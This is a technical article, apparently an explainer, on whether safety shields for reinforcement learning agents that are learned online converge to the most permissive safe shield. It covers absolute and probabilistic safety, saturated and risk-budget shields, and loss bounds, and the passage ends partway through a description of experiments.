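# Do shields learned online converge to the most permissive safe shield?

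## Shields, learned models and the question of convergence

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, observes what follows, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. It finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it, so nothing in this procedure keeps it away from dangerous actions. A shield is a rule that determines which actions the agent may take in each situation. It blocks the others, both during and after training. Engineers first built shields for reactive systems, which are controllers that respond to a stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

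A shield's safety guarantee is only as good as its model of the environment, and in most applications nobody has an exact model. A natural remedy is to estimate the model while the agent acts and recompute the shield as the estimate improves. It is not obvious that this procedure converges to the shield that the true model would give.

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for each state s and available action a, a probability distribution over next states. The support of the pair (s, a), written supp(s, a), is the set of next states with positive probability. The supports of all pairs form the graph of the MDP, which shows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

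A small example is a grid with cells a1, a2, a3 in the top row and b1, b2, b3 below them. Cell a3 is a pit. The agent starts in b1 and can move up, down, left or right to any neighbouring cell. In the bottom row, every move succeeds. In the top row, whatever move the agent chooses, a wind blowing towards the pit carries it one cell to the right instead with probability 0.1. The support of (a1, down) is therefore {b1, a2}, and the support of (a2, down) is {b2, a3}.

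A safety specification names the bad states, here only a3. Absolute safety requires that the agent reach a bad state with probability zero, while probabilistic safety allows some stated probability. If the requirement concerns a sequence of events, engineers write it as a temporal-logic formula and translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state once the run breaks the requirement. They then pair each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton, and the bad states of this product are the pairs that contain the error state.

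Alshiekh and colleagues treat a 100-litre water tank this way. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The product has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93, because up to 2 litres a second may flow in before the valve can close again.

### Computing the shield from a known model

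For absolute safety the probabilities drop out and only the supports matter. The computation starts from W₀, the set of all states that are not bad. In each round it keeps only the states from which some action is sure to stay inside the current set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wᵢ : supp(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action a }

When a round deletes nothing, the set W that remains is final, and the shield allows action a in state s exactly when supp(s, a) ⊆ W. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) do the same computation by growing a set of dangerous states backwards from the bad ones, in time linear in the size of the graph.

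In the grid, W₀ contains every cell except a3. The first round deletes a2, because from there the wind can blow the agent into the pit whatever it does. It keeps a1, because both moves from a1 lead only to cells in W₀. The second round deletes a1, because each of those moves may end in a2, which is now deleted. The third round deletes nothing, so W is the bottom row, and the shield allows only the four sideways moves along it.

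| Pair | Next cells | Least risk of the pit | Absolute safety | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, right) | a2 | 0.1 | block | block |
| (a1, down) | b1, a2 | 0.01 | block | allow |
| (a2, left) | a1, a3 | 0.109 | block | block |
| (a2, right) | a3 | 1 | block | block |
| (a2, down) | b2, a3 | 0.1 | block | block |
| (b1, up) | a1 | 0.01 | block | allow |
| (b1, right) | b2 | 0 | allow | allow |
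| (b2, left) | b1 | 0 | allow | allow |
| (b2, right) | b3 | 0 | allow | allow |
| (b2, up) | a2 | 0.1 | block | block |
| (b3, left) | b2 | 0 | allow | allow |
| (b3, up) | a3 | 1 | block | block |

In a deleted cell, every action has a positive probability of leading to the pit or to a cell deleted in an earlier round, so whatever the agent does, it may reach the pit within a few steps. From a cell in W, the agent can stay in W forever. The shield therefore blocks no policy that has zero risk, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) lists it as both safe and maximally permissive.

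Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is as permissive as the available knowledge allows. The shield works from an abstraction, a coarse model that may include behaviour the real environment never shows. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and the observations so far, and in which the action has a positive probability of leading to a violation. A more exact model may allow more actions.

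For each state-action pair, a shield for probabilistic safety computes the probability of reaching the pit if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It allows the pair if this risk is at most a threshold θ. With θ = 0.05, the agent may go up from b1, because the wind would have to strike twice in a row to put it in the pit. In a2 no action meets the threshold, so practical shields allow the safest actions available. This is one of several probabilistic shields, and the choice among them affects what a learner can converge to.

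### Learning the model while acting

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest form of the online loop. The agent knows the graph but not the transition probabilities, and all counts start at zero. After each step, the algorithm adds one to the count N(s, a, s′) of the observed transition. Every 1,000 episodes by default, it re-estimates the model from the counts and computes a new shield, under which the agent continues.

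The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency, N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a). This frequency doesn't show how many visits it is based on, so most methods put an interval around it that narrows as visits accumulate. This gives an interval MDP, in which each probability is known only to lie in a range. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds an interval MDP from a fixed dataset, with intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at a stated confidence.

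If the learner knows the graph at the start, it has nothing to learn for absolute safety, because the supports already determine W. The difficulty arises for absolute safety when the graph is unknown, and for probabilistic safety when the probabilities are unknown.

An interval MDP stands for many possible models at once, and the shield has to settle on one of them. Write P(s, a) for the set of distributions that are consistent with the data on a pair. The worst-case risk r of the pair satisfies

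r(s, a) = max over p ∈ P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · r(s′), with r(s′) = min over a′ of r(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′, and r equals 1 in bad states. (A state from which the agent can certainly stay safe has r equal to 0.) A pessimistic shield allows a pair if this worst-case risk is at most θ, and such a pair is certified. An optimistic shield replaces the max by a min, and so allows a pair if it is safe under the best model that is consistent with the data.

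Suppose the learner knows the graph but has no data on the wind. The chance of a gust in a1 or a2 could then be anything from almost 0 to almost 1. The pessimistic shield estimates the risk of (b1, up) as close to 1 and blocks it. The learner would need enough data on stepping down from a1 and a2 to bring the product of the two upper bounds down to 0.05 before it could certify this pair. The optimistic shield estimates the same risk as close to 0 and allows the move. It also allows (b2, up), whose true risk is 0.1, until data from a2 show that no move there is safe enough.

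Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at the stated confidence, every action their pessimistic shield allows meets the threshold in the true MDP. They add that this shield may be more conservative than one computed from the true probabilities. By the same reasoning, an optimistic shield allows every action the true-model shield allows, as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. The true-model shield therefore lies between the two in permissiveness, and more data on the relevant state-action pairs brings them together.

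Both attitudes predate these names. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) takes the pessimistic approach for environments in which each action has a single outcome. Its method maps each untried state-action pair to all of its possible outcomes, and counts a state as safe only if some action has all those outcomes inside the safe set. The method needs an initial safe set, and anything it certifies as safe stays certified, because a set that is safe given some knowledge is also safe given more.

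*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014) takes the optimistic side. There a state becomes known after enough visits, and a path that runs into an unknown state counts as a success. A policy that looks optimal in this model but falls short in reality must then have a real chance of visiting an unknown state, and so of producing the missing data. (Heck and colleagues also speak of optimistic and pessimistic shields, but theirs know the true model and differ in what they assume about the agent's behaviour on branches that the current run did not take.)

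A compliant learner takes only actions that its current shield allows, even while exploring. Writers on safe exploration usually assume such a learner, but Brorholt and colleagues' agent is not compliant. At each step, it has a 0.05 probability of picking at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks.

### What convergence can mean

A finite MDP has finitely many state-action pairs, so a learned shield has converged once it stops changing and agrees with its target. Under the strictest criterion, it must allow the same actions in every state as the shield computed from the true model.

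Requiring the learned shield to equal the true-model shield in every state may be stricter than anyone needs. Suppose the grid had a sheltered room that the agent could enter only through a1. Under absolute safety, the true-model shield allows movement inside the room but never lets an agent that starts in b1 get there, so a learner that never certifies those moves loses nothing. It is therefore reasonable to require equality only in states the agent can reach from its start. Heck and colleagues make the related general point that two different shields can allow exactly the same policies, and that what a shield does after a history no allowed policy produces is irrelevant. Reachability can be defined under either the learned shield or the true-model shield, because if the two allow the same actions in every state reachable under one of them, they also lead to the same states.

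An even weaker requirement is equal best return, which means that the best policy under the learned shield earns as much reward as the best policy under the true-model shield. Suppose the learner does not know the graph and has certified only the moves back and forth between b1 and b2. The missing certificate for (b2, right) does not lower the best return if the reward is in b2, but it prevents the learner from ever collecting a reward in b3.

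Experiments usually report something close to this last measure. In Brorholt and colleagues' simulated task near a gravity well, agents averaged a final reward of 19.86 under a shield computed from the true model and 8.27 under the default learned shield. Both figures also depend on how well the agents had learned to collect reward by the end of training, so the gap does not measure only the difference between the shields.

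When Alshiekh and colleagues discuss convergence, they mean convergence of the agent's policy, not of the shield, which they take as given. The shield and the MDP together form another MDP with some actions removed, so any learning algorithm that converges on standard MDPs also converges on this one. For this to hold, the learner must in general see the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. If the shield replaces blocked actions instead of listing the allowed ones, the rule for choosing the replacement must also stay constant over time. Koenighofer and colleagues give the general condition that the shield's restrictions must not change.

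In the online loop, the shield changes. Brorholt and colleagues found that in three of their five environments, the agent's reward dropped after the first shield update, because the agent was in effect facing a new environment. If the learned shield eventually settles, the older convergence result applies from that point on, provided that the agent's algorithm still explores enough to recover from what it learned earlier. But the result applies even if that shield is not the most permissive safe one, so an agent confined to b1 and b2 can still converge to the best policy for those two cells.

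The estimators that Brorholt and colleagues use all converge to the true probabilities as the visits to each transition go to infinity, but the shield can prevent those visits. This happens to a compliant learner that knows the graph, starts in b1 and follows a pessimistic shield with θ = 0.05. The move up from b1 is in fact safe enough, but the learner needs data from the top row to certify it, and the shield blocks every way into that row. The counts there stay at zero, so each recomputation returns the same shield. Further conditions are therefore needed to guarantee that the loop reaches the true-model shield.

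## Which shield of the true model is the limit

A learned shield can converge to the most permissive safe shield only if the true model has one. Such a shield always exists under absolute safety but may not exist under probabilistic safety. When it doesn't, the possible limits differ in how much they allow and in whether they keep the risk within bounds.

### Absolute safety has a single target

The idea of a controller that forbids as little as possible predates shielding. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisors, controllers that keep a system such as a production line within its specification by disabling some of its events. Under their basic assumptions, a least restrictive supervisor exists, which permits everything that any correct supervisor permits.

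Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, asked the same question about games between a controller and its environment. They let a strategy permit several moves at once, and rank strategies by the plays each permits. In a safety game, the controller wins if play never enters a forbidden position. Every such game has a most permissive winning strategy, and the deletion procedure that yields W also finds it. The procedure deletes a controller's position if every move from there leaves the current set, and an environment's position if some move does. The strategy then permits every move that stays in the remaining set. No winning strategy can permit more, because from a deleted position the environment can force play into a forbidden one.

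An MDP under absolute safety is a safety game in which chance replaces the environment. Only the supports of the transition distributions matter, so chance is as dangerous as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome.

Bernet and colleagues also prove that essentially only safety games have a most permissive winning strategy. Suppose a robot may wait in a room but must eventually leave it. A strategy that permits it to wait for ten steps wins, and so does one that permits a thousand. But a strategy that permits every finite wait also permits the robot to wait forever, so no winning strategy permits them all. Probabilistic safety has a similar problem, because risks that are acceptable individually can together exceed the allowed risk.

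### A positive risk bound leaves no single target

Let ν be a bound on the total risk, which is the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state from its start. A policy is safe if its total risk is at most ν. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed distribution over actions, and returns the distribution to execute. The shield therefore has unlimited memory of the current run. They state two requirements:

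- Strong safety: the shield turns every policy into a safe one.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield leaves every safe policy unchanged.

A shield that meets both requirements allows exactly the safe policies. Any two such shields therefore allow the same policies, although they may replace a blocked proposal with different actions.

When ν = 0, the shield for absolute safety meets both requirements. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP has no shield that meets both.

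Their proof for ν = 0.5 uses the following MDP. The agent starts in s₀, where its only action leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. In s₁ and in s₂ it can choose between a safe action, which ends the run safely, and a risky action, which leads to the bad state for certain. There are four deterministic policies:

| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Total risk | Safe for ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
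| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield meets both requirements and the agent follows the policy in the last row. When the agent reaches s₁ and proposes the risky action, the shield either changes the proposal or lets it through.

If the shield changes this proposal, it also changes the proposal of an agent that is risky in s₁ and safe in s₂, because the two agents have the same history and make the same proposal up to this point, so the shield cannot treat them differently. But the second agent's policy is safe, so changing its proposal contradicts strong permissiveness.

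If the shield allows the risky action in s₁, it must change the risky action in s₂, or else the total risk would be 1. It then also changes the action of an agent that proposes the safe action in s₁ and the risky one in s₂. That agent's policy is also safe, so the shield again violates strong permissiveness.

A small change to the first step covers the other values of ν. For ν = 0.05, for example, the first step can lead to each of s₁, s₂ and the bad state with probability 0.025, and otherwise to a safe end. Taking the risky action in one branch then gives a total risk of 0.05, and taking it in both gives 0.075.

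Total risk depends on what the agent would do in every branch, but the shield's history covers only the branch that occurred. More memory would not help, because the shield already has the whole history.

A shield can still meet one of the two requirements if it makes an assumption about the other branches. Heck and colleagues construct one shield that assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those branches and another that assumes the safest. The first is always safe, but in the five-state example it blocks both risky actions. The second allows every safe policy, but in that example it also allows the policy that takes both risky actions, whose total risk is 1. The true model and ν determine each shield uniquely, so either could serve as a limit, although neither is a most permissive safe shield.

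### Saturated shields

Heck and colleagues weaken the permissiveness requirement instead. They call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows all the policies it allows and at least one more.

In the five-state example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only in s₁ and another allows it only in s₂. There are infinitely many others, because agents may randomise. For any x between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the risky action with probability up to x in s₁ and up to 1 − x in s₂. The maximum total risk is then 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5, which equals the bound.

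Every MDP that has a safe policy has a saturated shield, although the general proof needs the axiom of choice. No saturated shield is more permissive than another, but saturated shields can differ greatly in the reward they make possible. Suppose the risky action earns 10 in s₁ and 1 in s₂, and the safe actions earn nothing. The best safe policy earns 5 on average. Under the saturated shield that allows the risky action only in s₂, no policy earns more than 0.5.

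Heck and colleagues construct such shields by starting from the shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a list of recorded choices, each with the history that led to it. For each entry, the algorithm computes the risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed this choice. It adds the choice if and only if this risk is at most ν.

The order of the list matters. If the risky action in s₁ comes first in the example, the algorithm accepts it and later rejects the one in s₂, because together they would allow a total risk of 1. The reverse order gives the opposite result. Choices of little value can therefore use up the risk that would have allowed better ones. Heck and colleagues suggest putting another shield in front of the construction to filter the early entries.

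Under their Theorem 8, the construction converges in the sense that, after any finite list, some saturated shield makes the same decision as the constructed shield on every entry. The theorem doesn't determine in advance which saturated shield this is, and the construction may not reach it in finite time.

The online version begins with no recorded choices. After each episode, the algorithm considers whether to allow the choices the agent proposed, and it uses the enlarged shield in the next episode. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on. The algorithm can assess an action the agent has proposed but never executed because the MDP is known. The learner stuck in the bottom row of the grid could not do this, because its model was unknown and proposing an action gave it no information about the action's outcomes.

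Heck and colleagues show in their Lemma 11 that updating the shield after every step can admit unsafe policies, although it makes safe new choices available at once. Suppose the agent always proposes the risky action. Whether it arrives in s₁ or s₂, the update accepts the risky action there, since the shield doesn't yet allow the one in the other state. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the agent reaches the bad state in both cases, so its total risk is 1. With one update per episode, the shield is fixed before chance selects the branch.

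In experiments on four models, the online shield was only slightly less permissive than one built in advance from a million recorded steps. But the online shield can need a lot of data because it decides separately for every history. In a drone-delivery task with ν = 0.2, a randomly acting agent kept 72.2% of its choices under the online shield, the same as under the shield that allows only the safest actions.

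A shield that uses only the current state generalises faster, and in the same task it allowed 81.2% of choices. But ignoring history can make a shield more restrictive. In a small grid with a pit and ν = 0.1, such a shield allowed a reward-seeking agent 2.0% of its choices, while the online shield allowed 20.4%. The saturation requirement has a version for shields without memory that compares them only with one another. The most permissive shield therefore depends partly on what history the shield may use.

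### Shields that assess each action separately

The threshold shield allows a pair if its risk is at most θ. The true model and θ determine its decision on every pair, so there is no need to choose among saturated shields. But this risk is calculated assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action, which the shield doesn't enforce.

In the grid with θ = 0.05, the agent may go up from b1 and come back down. Each trip has a 0.01 probability of ending in the pit, so the risk over six trips is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.059. An agent that keeps making trips eventually falls into the pit with probability 1, even though the shield allows each step up from b1 and down from a1.

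The threshold shield can also be too strict. In the five-state example with θ = 0.5, it blocks the risky actions in both s₁ and s₂, because each certainly leads to the bad state. But a policy that takes only one of them has a total risk of 0.5 and would be safe.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed threshold. Their reason is that in some states every action is dangerous, and one of them may still be much safer than the others. Their δ-shield, for a number δ between 0 and 1, allows action a in state s if

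δ · r(s, a) ≤ r(s)

where r(s, a) is the risk of the pair and r(s) is the lowest risk of any action in s. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Since it never blocks the safest action, the agent always has a move, and the lowest achievable risk stays the same.

In cell a2 of the grid, the safest action is to go down, with a risk of 0.1. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 also allows the agent to go left, with a risk of 0.109, but not to go right, into the pit. In b1 the lowest risk is 0, so the shield blocks the move up for every positive δ, however small the risk of that move.

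The same thing happened in the benchmarks of Heck and colleagues. Some policy had zero risk in each benchmark, so the δ-shield allowed no risky choice. They therefore also tested an additive variant. In a power-management task with ν = 0.01, this variant allowed every choice of a reward-seeking agent, and the agent's total risk was 0.479. The online shield kept the risk at 0.010 and allowed 79.0% of the choices.

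Another example from Heck and colleagues shows how risks that are acceptable separately add up. The agent passes two points before a last step with an unavoidable risk of 0.1. At each point it may accept an additional 0.1 risk of immediate failure. The total risk is 0.19 if it accepts once and 0.271 if it accepts twice. A threshold shield with θ = 0.2 and a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 would each let the agent accept both risks, because they assess the second choice without regard to the first. To keep the total within 0.2, a shield that let the agent accept the first risk would have to remember this and block the second.

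### A shield that carries a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, condense this memory into a single number, the risk that the agent may still take. This budget q starts at ν. At each step the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. For a single action with transition probabilities p, the shield accepts the choice if

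Σ p(s′) · v(s′) ≤ q, with v(s′) ≥ r(s′) for every s′

When the agent reaches the next state s′, v(s′) becomes its new budget. If the agent randomises, the inequality applies to the average over its actions. The condition v(s′) ≥ r(s′) ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget.

This bounds the total risk because the average budget can never rise from one step to the next, so it never exceeds ν. A bad state has a least risk of 1 and therefore requires a budget of 1. The average budget is thus at least the probability that the agent has reached a bad state, so that probability cannot exceed ν.

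In the five-state example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To take the risky action in s₁, it needs a budget of 1 there, so it must assign 0 to s₂. To take the risky action in s₂, it must do the opposite. To be free to take it in both states, it would have to assign 1 to each, but the shield rejects this in s₀ because the average would be 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.5.

This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues. Their proof depends on two agents that arrive in s₁ with the same history and propose the same action but have different plans for s₂. Under the budget shield, these agents have already declared different budgets, which give the shield information about the branch that didn't occur. A history of states and actions doesn't contain this information. The agent gets more freedom but has to plan its risk in advance.

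The budget also limits how many trips the agent can make into the top row of the grid. Suppose that ν = 0.05 and the agent goes up from b1 with its whole budget. Before it moves down from a1, it must assign at least 0.1 to a2, where the wind takes it with probability 0.1, and this uses 0.01 of the budget. The remaining 0.04 is for b1, which the agent reaches with probability 0.9, so it can arrive there with a budget of 0.04 / 0.9, or about 0.044. After six trips without a gust, the budget is about 0.006, which is less than the least risk of a1, so the shield blocks the way up.

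If a gust carries the agent to a2 and the agent gets back down, it has no budget left and must stay in the bottom row. This plan has a total risk of about 0.047. The agent could also assign more budget to a2 and make five trips regardless of the wind, for a total risk of about 0.049.

More generally, an agent with a safe policy can assign each next state the policy's risk from that state. These risks average to the policy's current risk, so the assignment stays within the budget. The budget shield therefore allows every safe policy of a known MDP, provided it uses the exact least risks.

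Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward, that an optimal policy under this shield is optimal among all safe policies. If the shield uses upper bounds on the least risks, the best return under the shield approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, as long as some policy has a total risk strictly below ν. For ν = 0, the construction is almost the same as the classical shield. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the construction to robust MDPs, in which each distribution is known only to lie in a set, and again state optimality in terms of return.

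The budgets make the learning problem larger, because each state includes a continuous budget and each action includes an assignment of new budgets. In the 2025 experiments, shielded agents stayed safe throughout training but mostly learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route to the goal led through lava. The 2026 implementation uses a heuristic to choose the budgets, so what an agent learns in practice may fall short of what the shield allows.

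### The limit depends on the kind of shield

| Shield of the true model | Unique | Bounds total risk | Allows every safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety (ν = 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Saturated | no | yes | not in general |
| Threshold | yes | no | no |
| δ-shield | yes | no | no |
| Risk budget | yes, with exact least risks | yes | yes, if the agent declares budgets |

For a learner that aims at absolute safety, the limit is the shield computed from W, at least in the states that the agent can reach. For a learner with a threshold shield, the limit is the threshold shield of the true model, which is the most permissive in the sense that it allows every state-action pair with a risk of at most θ. Even full convergence to this shield does not bound the total risk, and the same is true of δ-shields.

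Best return is the more useful measure for a learner with a risk budget. The budgets the shield accepts shift gradually as the estimates improve, so the learned shield can keep getting closer to the true one without equalling it after any finite amount of data. Saturated shields have no comparable convergence result for unknown models, because the construction by Heck and colleagues assumes full knowledge of the MDP.

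## The case for sampling every pair first

The compliant learner in the grid gets stuck because its shield determines which data it can collect. With a simulator or a set of old records, the learner can instead sample every state-action pair as often as it needs before the agent acts, and the uncertainty set of each pair shrinks towards the true distribution. If the learner also knows the graph, the worst-case risk of each pair approaches the true risk. A pessimistic threshold shield therefore eventually certifies every pair whose true risk is below θ. At the stated confidence, it never allows a pair whose true risk is above θ, however few samples it has.

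The grid needs fairly few samples. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts an interval of ±√(ln(2/δ) / 2N) around an estimated probability. N is the number of samples of the pair, and δ is the accepted chance that this one interval misses the true value. They accept a total error chance of 0.1 and divide it equally among the grid's 15 transitions, so δ = 0.1/15.

Suppose the wind blows in exactly a tenth of the samples. After 187 samples of each pair, the upper bound on the probability of wind is about 0.2235. The worst-case risk of going up from b1 is the product of two such bounds, just under 0.05, so the shield certifies the move. It still blocks (b2, up), which has a worst-case risk of 0.2235 and a true risk of 0.1. The other decisions are also correct by then, so the learned shield equals the true-model shield.

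### From samples to a shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a three-step pipeline. First, a simulator draws next states for every pair, and the algorithm computes an exact Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability, with a joint confidence of 0.95. The designer must know either the graph or a minimum transition probability. Knowing the minimum lets the algorithm rule out transitions that never appear in a large enough sample.

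The simulator only has to cover the part of the environment that matters for safety. In one test environment, a version of Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The coins have up to 2²⁸ configurations but don't affect safety, so the shield uses a model with only 4,624 states, which record the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost.

The second step computes an upper bound β(s) on the least worst-case risk from each state s. If the bound at the start state is at most ν, the algorithm builds a risk-budget shield, which now requires the average next budget to stay within the current one under every distribution in the uncertainty set. Otherwise, it cannot build a shield. In the third step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent with the shield active.

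The main objection to this approach is that the learner has no shield during the first step. To draw 187 samples of every pair in the grid, a learner in the real environment would fall into the pit about 411 times. Of these falls, 187 would come from (a2, right), 187 from (b3, up), and about 19 each from (a2, left) and (a2, down). A learner that knows the graph could skip most pairs, but it would still need the data on (a2, down). The safety guarantee applies only once the shield exists, so it does not cover a learner that must gather its data safely.

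Simulators and logs often exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from prior data, taken from earlier runs or a simulator, and in a simulator a fall does no harm. A simulator can also be available when the model is unknown, because a program can return a next state without giving its probability. But the guarantee then applies to the simulator's transition probabilities, and it carries over to the real environment only if those probabilities are right or the uncertainty sets are wide enough to include the real ones. In the experiments the agent also trains on the simulator, where unsafe behaviour is harmless, so the shield is mainly useful in deployment.

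### Safety on the unknown model

Theorem 3 of the paper states that if the uncertainty sets contain the true distributions, every policy that complies with the shield has a total risk of at most ν in the true MDP.

The proof treats the uncertainty as an adversary who, at every step, can pick any distribution in the chosen pair's set. The average budget cannot rise whatever the adversary picks, so the argument for a known model still applies. An adversary who always picks the true distributions produces the true MDP, so the bound holds for it too.

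The theorem bounds the agent's risk in a run by ν, with 0.95 confidence over the random draw of the dataset. For up to 5% of datasets, some interval misses the true value, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the agent's risk.

The theorem requires no more samples than it takes to build a shield. At the same confidence, an agent with a small dataset is therefore as safe as one with a large dataset, but it has fewer choices. If the designer collects more data and recomputes the shield, the theorem holds for each shield separately. For a joint confidence of 0.95 over ten shields, the designer could build each at 0.995 or use intervals valid for all sample sizes at once.

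### The loss of return

Theorem 4 bounds how much reward the agent loses because the shield uses uncertainty sets instead of the true probabilities. It compares the best policy under the learned shield with the best safe policy in the true MDP. In the undiscounted case, where rewards count equally whenever they arrive, the loss is at most

2B · ( ε + ηH / (κ + ηH) )

where H is short for the paper's H_max. The total return always lies between −B and B, so no loss can exceed 2B. The other terms are as follows:

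- The certificate error ε arises because the algorithm may stop before its upper bounds β reach the exact worst-case risks. If d is the largest remaining gap, then ε = d / (d + ν − β(s₀)), where s₀ is the start. More computation reduces it, without any new data.
- The model error η is the largest total variation distance between the true distribution of a pair and any distribution in its uncertainty set. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
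- The hitting-time bound H is an upper limit on the expected number of steps until the run either reaches a bad state or enters a group of safe states that it never leaves. It must hold for every deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the automaton's state, and for every model in the uncertainty sets.
- The slack κ is the distance between ν and the worst-case risk of some safer policy. It must be positive.

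The proof starts from the best safe policy in the true MDP. At each step, the true model and the adversary's model can be coupled so that their next states differ with probability at most η. The outcome is settled after at most H steps on average, so the policy's worst-case risk exceeds its true risk by at most ηH. The worst-case risk may therefore be as high as ν + ηH, which the shield would not accept.

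To bring the risk back to ν, the agent tosses a biased coin before the run. With probability r = ηH / (κ + ηH) it follows the safer policy, whose worst-case risk is at most ν − κ, and otherwise it follows the best one. The total worst-case risk is then at most

(1 − r)(ν + ηH) + r(ν − κ) = ν

The agent behaves differently from the best safe policy with probability r, and the resulting loss is at most 2B. This gives the second part of the bound.

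Suppose that the certificate error is zero, H is 10 and κ is 0.1:

| Model error η | ηH | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.82 B |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.18 B |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.02 B |

With η = 0.01, the agent could still lose half the range of returns. The bound becomes useful once ηH is well below κ, and then falls roughly in proportion to η. But the width of a confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so each further row of the table takes about a hundred times as much data as the row before.

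The model error is a maximum over all pairs, so a single unsampled pair can make the bound useless. If a pair has two possible successors and no data, its uncertainty set includes almost every way of dividing the probability between them, and η is at least about 0.5. With the same H and κ, the bound on the loss is then at least 1.96B, while the loss itself can never exceed 2B. The theorem is therefore practically useless for a compliant learner that leaves even one such pair unsampled, whether or not the pair matters for reward.

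### How the hitting-time bound grows

Where nothing better is available, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer a general formula:

H = n / pⁿ

Here n is the number of states of the MDP times the number of states of the automaton, and p is the smallest transition probability that any model in the uncertainty sets allows. From any state where the outcome is still open, some path of at most n steps leads to a state where it is settled. Each step on this path has probability at least p, so the run completes the whole path with probability at least pⁿ. The expected number of attempts is at most 1/pⁿ, and each takes at most n steps.

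The table shows this bound for p = 0.1 and the model error at which the loss bound equals B when κ = 0.1.

| States n | H | Model error η for a bound of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 0.0000025 |
| 6 | 6 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

For the 4,624 states of the Pacman model, H would have more than 4,600 digits. No realistic amount of data could offset that.

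The actual hitting time can be far shorter. In the grid, the deterministic policy that delays the outcome longest goes up from b1, tries to come straight back down, and keeps repeating this. It takes 219 steps on average to fall into the pit, while the formula for six states gives 6 million. Even with 219 steps, the theorem gives a weak guarantee. The agent can stay in the bottom row at no risk, so ν = 0.05 gives κ = 0.05, and with η = 0.001 the loss bound is about 1.6 B.

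A second version of the theorem covers discounted rewards, where each step reduces the weight of later rewards by a factor γ. It avoids H by comparing policies over T steps only, after which the agent switches to the policy with the least worst-case risk. If no single reward exceeds Z in absolute value, the loss is at most

2Z / (1 − γ) · ( ε + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ) )

for the best choice of T. A late switch costs little reward, because γᵀ is then small, but it leaves more steps over which model errors accumulate. The term Δ is the largest difference between the least risks in the learned and true models. Even if ε and Δ are zero, γ = 0.95, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001 give a bound of about 0.82 times the largest possible return, with the switch after 47 steps. In practice Δ is rarely zero, and because safety is not discounted, small errors over a long run can make it large.

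Both versions still imply convergence. If some policy has a true risk strictly below ν and every uncertainty set shrinks to the true distribution, then η and Δ tend to zero while κ stays positive. With enough computation, the loss then also tends to zero. The theorem therefore supports this approach in the limit, but it is too loose to be useful for estimating how much data an engineer needs unless the problem is very small or very short.

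The theorem also requires that the history the shield observes determine the full history. Otherwise, the best safe policy might rely on details the shield doesn't observe. Pacman meets this requirement because the path through the maze determines which coins are left. In one of the other test environments, the shield doesn't observe the fill level of a data buffer, which changes at random, so Theorem 4 doesn't apply, though Theorem 3 still does.

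### Experiments with a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the pipeline on two variants each of three environments:

- In media streaming, the agent keeps a buffer of 20 packets from running empty. One variant limits how often it may use the fast download rate, and the other limits a danger level that rises and falls at random. Each limit must hold with a probability of at least 0.5.
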